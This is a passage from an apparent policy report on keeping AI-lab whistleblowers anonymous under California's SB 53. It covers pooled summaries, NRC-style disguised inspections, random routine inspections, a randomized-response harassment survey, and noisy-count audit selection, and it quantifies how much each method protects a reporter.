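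Developers could run a pool themselves, as airlines partly do through ASIAS. They already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It has the expertise, and it can reach the engineers who could fix a shared flaw. But it is a poor choice for reports that accuse managers, because the managers' companies fund it. An employee has little reason to think her report would stay hidden from the managers it accuses.

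The most interesting candidate is an evaluator that works inside several developers. In its executive order, California asked whether every large frontier developer should have to host an independent verification organization, a state-certified body that would carry out periodic audits and evaluations on site. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its certification criteria. The November recommendations go further by including independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

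An evaluator that worked at all five developers in the example would know whether the other four also had failed cyberattack evaluations, so it could judge better than any other intake body whether a pooled sentence fits all five. It might also already have the Heron test records, which would let it check a report without asking for anything unusual.

The evaluator's position also has drawbacks. Employees would be seen talking to it, or would leave a trace in the building's access records and calendars. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's questions could perhaps replace it. And under California's new certification law, these organizations make recommendations that somebody else has to enforce.

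It would probably work best to combine the two, with staff reporting to a regulator that has the power to act, and the regulator asking evaluators at several companies whether a problem is common before deciding how to word it. The regulator should ask every evaluator the same general question, because a question about Heron sent only to Heron's developer would reveal the report. Each additional organization that sees the detailed version could also leak it.

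### What the public loses

Readers can't use a pooled summary to hold any one developer to account. CalMatters points out that readers of California's report won't learn which AI models pose the threats it describes. If one developer keeps releasing models after failed tests, customers won't know to avoid it and investors won't know to question its board. Pooling also hurts developers with good records, because readers may suspect every developer equally.

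The loss is hardest to justify for incidents that companies report themselves. No employee needs protection, since the company already knows who filed the report. Omitting the company's name may encourage candor, but SB 53 makes these reports compulsory. It would make sense for OES to name the developer in these cases, except where that would endanger security.

However, if the summary names the developer in every incident the developer reported and omits the name only when someone else did, a missing name suggests that an insider made the report. To avoid this, OES would have to omit some names from the companies' own reports as well, or publish the insiders' reports only as totals.

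*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve others, says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Incident reports can often serve that purpose without naming the company. Legislators who learn that four developers released models after failed tests can write a rule about launches without knowing which four. But they may need a specific example to persuade anyone to pass the rule, and they can't tell from a pooled summary whether it worked at a particular company.

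Instead of pooling reports, an intake body can sometimes name the developer and generalize what happened. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 people at Heron's developer work on models, tests or launches, and any of them could have complained that the company releases models before dealing with failed tests. If the body publishes only the company's name and this general complaint, each of the 300 has a 0.3% chance of being the author. That is lower than the 0.5% chance in a perfect pool of 200, and the public learns which company to question.

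If the intake body waits until three people have made the same complaint, it can report that number, which makes the entry much harder to dismiss. Each of the 300 people then has a 1% chance of being one of the three.

But naming the company puts anyone who has already objected back in danger. When the pooled reports didn't name companies, the engineer who opposed Heron's launch in writing had a 10% chance of being the author. Naming her employer raises that back to 50%, so an intake body should ask whether anyone has raised the matter internally before deciding whether to name the company.

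## Investigating a report without revealing that it was made

A regulator can keep a report confidential and still expose its author by acting on it. Suppose one of Heron's testers writes to a regulator on Monday, and on Thursday an inspector asks the company for its cyberattack evaluations. Careful rewording of her report can't protect her, because managers will assume from the request alone that somebody talked, and they know which forty people had something to report.

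The regulator can disguise the inspection as a routine one, as nuclear inspectors have done for decades. It can also carry out so many inspections without any report that one more is little evidence that someone made a report. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how many unprompted inspections this takes.

### Disguising the inspection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees nuclear power plants and other users of radioactive material, and looks into allegations from people who work there. A board of NRC managers reviews each allegation and decides how to check it. If the board chooses an inspection, the inspector follows the NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002), which works roughly like this:

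1. The inspector reads the file and finds out whether the person who made the allegation has agreed to be named. If the two need to meet, they preferably do so during the inspection, provided that this wouldn't expose the person. Otherwise they meet away from the site, and the inspector brings a colleague and drives a private or rental car instead of a government one.
2. The visit resembles a routine inspection and covers the whole area of the company's program that the allegation concerns. The inspector starts near the alleged problem, but not so near as to seem to be looking for it.
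3. The inspector interviews as many people connected with that area as possible, preferably one at a time. The person who made the allegation can be among them only if a routine inspection would have included that person anyway.
4. The inspection report describes any problems and how the company resolved them, without mentioning an allegation. Papers about the allegation go into a separate file, under a number instead of a name.

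If managers ask whether someone complained, the inspector replies that inspectors can't discuss it. This works only if inspectors give the same reply on every visit. If they said "no" on routine visits, managers could tell from a refusal to answer that someone had complained.

The 2002 procedure is still current and appears in an index that the NRC (2026) issued in August. The agency's newer general rules are in *Management of Allegations* (2024), which the NRC's *Volume 8* lists as an active directive. Under these rules, staff neither confirm nor deny to a company or the public that a particular person made an allegation, and they need a senior official's approval before telling a company that an inspection concerns an allegation.

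Under the same directive, managers brief resident inspectors, who are assigned to one site, about open allegations there without saying who made them. This may be the best way to conceal that a report was made, because nobody is surprised when an inspector who is always on site looks at another set of records.

Labor inspectors in many countries work under a similar rule. Article 15(c) of the International Labour Organization's Convention 81, a 1947 treaty on labor inspection, requires them to keep the source of a complaint absolutely confidential. They must also not hint to the employer that a complaint led to the visit. National law can make exceptions.

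Disguising an investigation as a routine inspection takes time, since the inspector has to examine a whole program to check one claim. The disguise can also fail, and the NRC warns its inspectors that an unusual focus on one area may lead a company to suspect that someone has made an allegation. A regulator of AI developers would have a more basic problem. Few if any developers get regular visits from a government inspector, so for now almost any visit would stand out.

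### When the regulator asks the employer to investigate

The NRC often asks the company to look into an allegation itself and report back. It prefers this where possible because the company is responsible for safety and can quickly reach the staff, equipment and records involved. The NRC's letter to the company leaves out anything that could identify the person who complained, but it includes an allegation number, so the company knows that someone complained.

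According to the NRC, staff generally don't send such a letter in four situations:

- The company would need so much detail that it could work out who complained, and the person hasn't accepted that risk.
- The letter could spoil an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers, or against the people who would receive the letter.
- The information came from another government agency that objects to sharing it.

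The detailed Heron report would meet the first condition because only two people knew everything in it. It would probably also meet the third because it accuses the head of product. Under these rules, a regulator would normally inspect and tell the company nothing.

The exception is an "overriding safety issue", the NRC's term for a danger that calls for an immediate response. Staff then normally phone the company at once and confirm in writing, even if this exposes the person who complained. They try to tell that person but don't wait for an answer. Someone with a formal confidentiality agreement normally gets a chance to object, but staff can go ahead anyway. The agency can also disclose the person's name if the danger requires it.

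The NRC's exception seems right for a nuclear plant, where a day's delay could injure people, but it gives the least protection to those with the most urgent warnings. If an AI regulator copied it, a report that a dangerous model will launch next week would presumably qualify. Many less urgent reports might too, because almost any flaw in a powerful model can sound like an emergency. The regulator would need to define "emergency" narrowly. It should also follow the NRC in telling people about the exception when they first make contact, while they can still decide how much to say.

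POGO, a watchdog group, told the NRC in a letter that companies shouldn't investigate allegations against themselves. It argued that someone who goes to a regulator has probably already tried the company or fears retaliation, that a company has a conflict of interest when the failures are its management's, and that the NRC can compel people to testify while a company can't. The current directive partly addresses these objections by requiring NRC staff to verify some of the company's answer by other means. The agency also expects the company to justify how many people it interviewed, what it asked them and whether its samples were large enough. These checks don't prevent a company that wants to find the complainant from learning that there is one.

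Secrecy also hinders the investigation, since colleagues who could support the allegation don't know that anyone is asking. The NRC will, on very rare occasions, announce that an inspection follows from an allegation, in the hope that other employees will come forward. It normally does this only if the person who complained doesn't object. If the complaint is that the company punished someone for speaking up, the agency names that person to the company, because it can't investigate the punishment otherwise.

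### Inspections that nobody prompted

Even a perfectly disguised inspection gives something away if inspections mostly follow reports. Suppose a regulator always inspects a developer in the month after a report, and also makes routine inspections in randomly chosen months. Let σ₁ be the chance of an inspection in a month that follows a report, and σ₀ the chance in any other month. When an inspector arrives, managers should revise the odds that somebody reported:

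odds after = odds before × λ, where λ = σ₁/σ₀

If managers initially put the chance of a report at 10%, the odds were 1 to 9. With one routine inspection a year, σ₀ is 1/12 and λ is 12, so the odds become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. The last column of the table shows what this implies for the engineer who objected to Heron's launch in writing, if managers think there is a 50% chance that she wrote the report, given that there was one.

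| Routine inspections a year | λ | Chance that a report led to this inspection | Chance that the engineer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 12 | 57% | 29% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 1 | 10% | 5% |

Routine inspections help protect the engineer, whom editing the report couldn't protect, because they make managers doubt that there was a report. But they are expensive. Inspecting five developers four times a year means twenty inspections a year that no report prompted. Those inspections may also find problems, so not all of the money is spent on hiding reports.

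Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2019, argue that a high λ can also stop reports from arriving. Their model has an authority, a manager who may break the rules, and an employee who would know:

1. The authority commits to a chance of investigating after a report, and a chance of investigating without one.
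2. The manager decides whether to break the rules, and threatens to punish the employee if there is an investigation. He can't see reports, so he can't make the threat depend on them.
3. The employee reports him or stays silent.
4. The authority investigates or doesn't, and the manager carries out his threat if it does.

If the authority investigates only after a report, a manager can threaten an employee with severe retaliation without ever having to carry it out, because the employee stays silent and no investigation follows. The authority then can't tell whether it received no report because nothing is wrong or because the employee was afraid to make one.

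If the authority sometimes investigates without a report, the manager will sometimes have to punish an employee who stayed silent, as he wanted. He may lose a valuable member of staff or face a lawsuit. The employee also gains less from staying silent, since she may be punished for an investigation she didn't cause.

They illustrate the model with invented payoffs. The manager gains 5 from breaking the rules, loses 10 if the authority then investigates, and loses 20 for each unit of punishment he inflicts on the employee. With the employee's payoffs from the same example, their formulas imply that he can profitably silence her only if λ is above about 9.7. To deter him, the authority has to investigate half of all reports, so that his expected loss of 5 cancels his gain. To keep λ from rising above 9.7, it also has to investigate about 5% of the time when there is no report.

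In this example, ignoring half of the reports is better than acting on all of them. To keep λ low enough, an authority that investigated every report would also have to investigate more than 10% of the time when it had received no report, and unnecessary investigations are costly. Ignoring reports may be sensible for petty bribery, but it is hard to defend when someone reports that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks. An AI regulator should probably investigate every credible report of that kind and pay for the additional routine inspections.

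In the model, cover can also have drawbacks. It protects employees who make malicious accusations as well as those who make honest ones. And if investigations are painful even for innocent managers, conducting more of them without a report gives managers less reason to behave well.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest providing enough cover for people to start reporting, then increasing both kinds of investigation in proportion, so that λ stays the same. In their model, the manager's threats stay equally effective throughout this increase, so a fall in reports reflects a change in the manager's behavior rather than in how frightened staff are.

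### A survey that adds complaints at random

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) later tested a version of this idea in two garment factories in Bangladesh. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, they surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their direct supervisors. For a random group of workers, they recorded two of every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. If a complaint leaked, the supervisor couldn't be sure that the worker had made it.

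| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in an ordinary survey | Increase when some complaints were automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% |

These increases don't include the automatic complaints, which the researchers removed with a simple formula:

share who complained = (share recorded as complaints − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

The researchers estimated that 5.7% of workers complained of physical harassment. This implies that about 24.6% of recorded answers were complaints, and that workers had actually made only 23% of those complaints. The researchers could estimate how many complaints were real without knowing which ones.

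Older surveys tried to provide the same protection by asking people to roll a die in private and answer "yes" if certain numbers came up. Nervous people tend to ignore the die and answer "no", which removes the protection for everyone else. Having the survey software add the complaints avoids this problem, but workers have to trust that the software adds them.

The researchers also tried not asking some workers for the names of their supervisor and production team. This did not significantly increase reporting, perhaps because a worker who had just answered her own phone didn't feel anonymous. Removing such details may still make it harder for a supervisor to identify who complained, but the study didn't measure that.

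Without team names, the researchers couldn't calculate how many supervisors were responsible. In the groups that named their teams, 72% of teams had at least one member who reported threats, so the company couldn't solve the problem by firing a few supervisors.

The answers about teams also show that an information escrow would miss many cases if it waited for two complaints about the same supervisor. Among teams with at least one report of physical harassment, only 14% had a second. For sexual harassment, the figure was 8%. The true figures are probably higher, because the sample had only about seven workers per team and some victims still won't have spoken.

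### What a technical report can borrow from the survey

A false "yes" in the factory survey does little harm because nobody acts on a single "yes". But a regulator that invented a detailed safety report would lose its credibility, as would an intake body that padded a published batch with made-up reports.

A regulator could use the method before anyone writes a report. Suppose it asks all 2,000 staff at Heron's developer whether they know of a model that the company released after it exceeded a safety limit, and records 400 randomly chosen answers as "yes", whatever those people said. If the forty people who received the Heron summary all answer truthfully, about 432 answers will be recorded as "yes", and each person recorded that way has only a 9% chance of knowing of such a model.

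If the software gave each answer an independent 20% chance of becoming a "yes", the estimate of forty would have a standard error of 22 people, which is too large to be much use. If it always changes exactly 400 answers, the standard error falls to about three. But any total above 400 then proves that somebody really said "yes", so the regulator should keep the total to itself. Boudreau and colleagues likewise warn that fixing the number of automatic complaints improves the estimate but protects people less if the data leak.

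The survey would give the regulator a reason to inspect even if nobody had dared to send in a report. But the results could be misleading, because if 1% of the other staff misremembered, they would add about twenty mistaken answers. The regulator also couldn't learn from the survey which model was dangerous or what the managers knew. For details like these, it still needs detailed reports and has to add the randomness somewhere else.

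### Adding noise to the choice of whom to audit

Richter and Kusner add it to the choice of which company to audit. In their setup, an auditor receives reports about several companies and regularly picks one to audit. After an audit, earlier reports about that company no longer count. The reports stay secret, but everyone can see which company the auditor picks.

The observer is the audited company. It knows the auditor's exact method, sees every audit, and knows about every report except one, whose existence it is trying to determine. No real employer knows this much, but a method that protects a reporter from this observer also protects her from anyone who knows less.

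The guarantee is a form of differential privacy with ε at zero and a second number, δ, that limits how much one report can matter. For any possible pattern of audits,

P(pattern if she reported) ≤ P(pattern if she didn't) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. "Pattern" can also mean a set of patterns, such as all those in which her company's audit comes first.

The guarantee limits how well managers can guess. Suppose they think it equally likely that she reported and that she didn't. Without looking at the audits, they will be right half the time. Now suppose they use some rule for reading the audits, which says "she reported" with probability *t* when she did and *f* when she didn't. They are right with probability

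½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*)

The guarantee keeps *t* − *f* at or below δ. If managers start at even odds on whether she reported, the audits can raise their chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2. With δ at 0.2, they can be right at most 60% of the time. The maximum improvement is smaller at any other starting odds. For example, managers who think there is only a 10% chance that she reported are right 90% of the time by always guessing that she didn't, and the audits can raise that to at most 92%.

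The guarantee limits how often managers guess correctly overall, but it still allows an occasional report to be revealed with certainty. An auditor who followed the reports exactly one time in five, announced when that was happening, and otherwise chose at random would also satisfy δ = 0.2.

An auditor who always picks the developer with the most reports falls far short of that standard. If there are five developers and no reports, each has a 20% chance of an audit. A single report raises the reported developer's chance to 100%, so δ is at least 0.8.

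### Why simple randomness isn't enough

The obvious remedy is randomized response, in which the auditor sometimes ignores the reports and picks a company at random. Richter and Kusner prove that with *C* companies, an auditor using this method fails at least (*C* − 1)/*C* − δ of the time to pick the company with the most reports. For five companies and δ = 0.2, that is at least 60% of the time, compared with 80% if the auditor always ignored the reports.

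To hide a single report, the auditor has to choose a developer at random at least three times in four. The auditor is just as likely to pick the wrong developer when the leading developer is ahead by a hundred reports as when it is ahead by one.

Their alternative adds noise to the number of reports:

1. The auditor keeps a running count for each developer of reports since its last audit.
2. The auditor adds a random number, positive or negative, to each count.
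3. The developer with the highest noisy count gets the audit.
4. That developer's count starts again from zero, with fresh noise.

For a single audit decision, the noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = 1 / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At δ = 0.2 the noise has a standard deviation of about two reports. That is enough to hide one report but not enough to hide a large lead.

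Richter and Kusner put an upper bound on the error by adding up each rival's chance of overtaking the leader. With a lead of five reports over each of four rivals, the sum is 4 × Φ(−1.79), or about 15%. With a lead of one, it is 4 × Φ(−0.36), or 144%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. The sum counts some errors more than once, so the table also gives the error that the same noise produces when the four rivals are level with each other.

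| Leader's margin, in reports | Randomized response: error is at least | Noisy counter: error is at most | Noisy counter: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | No useful limit | 66% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 34% |
| 5 | 60% | 15% | 11% |

The noisy counter does much better than randomized response when many people complain about the same developer, but it can do slightly worse when there is only one report. It also needs more noise to protect a report over a series of audits, although the amount grows slowly with the number of audits. Planning for twelve audits instead of one makes the noise added at each decision 36% larger, so the auditor would need a lead of about seven reports to get the same 15% limit.

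### What this means when reports are rare

The company with the most AI safety reports may never lead the next by five. In a whole year, AIWI counted six anonymous disclosures about OpenAI and five about xAI. If all of these had gone to one auditor using the single-decision noise, OpenAI's noisy count would have been higher than xAI's only about 64% of the time. Ranking xAI first by mistake wouldn't matter much, since five disclosures are also a good reason for an audit, but a mistake about a single serious report would matter a great deal.

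No method can fully solve this. Suppose an auditor is equally likely to audit any one of five developers when there are no reports, and wants a 90% chance of auditing the right one after a single report. That report raises the developer's chance of being audited from 20% to 90%, so δ is at least 0.7. Managers who initially thought a report was as likely as not could correctly guess whether someone had reported 85% of the time.

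The auditor also can't get around the problem by counting an important report as five. Richter and Kusner show that the guarantee for someone who files *k* reports weakens to *k*δ. At δ = 0.2, five reports give a total of 1, which is no guarantee at all, and counting one report five times has the same effect. The guarantee also weakens for an employee who keeps writing because nobody seems to be listening. The auditor can set δ lower to allow for repeated reports, but then has to add more noise.

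The noisy counter suits complaints that many people share, such as shrinking testing periods, where the auditor can wait for a clear lead. A single report about a dangerous model needs a prompt inspection, which is best hidden among frequent routine ones. Even then, managers may reasonably suspect that someone reported.

Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations, because they couldn't obtain data from real audits. In the simulations, the counter performed nearly as well as an auditor who always followed the reports, while randomized response did much worse. They also assume that the auditor never leaks the reports. They warn that the guarantee covers only what managers learn from the choice of audits, not access logs, what managers already suspect, or an audit with too narrow a scope.

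The auditor can avoid the last of these problems by asking every company it audits for the same broad range of records.
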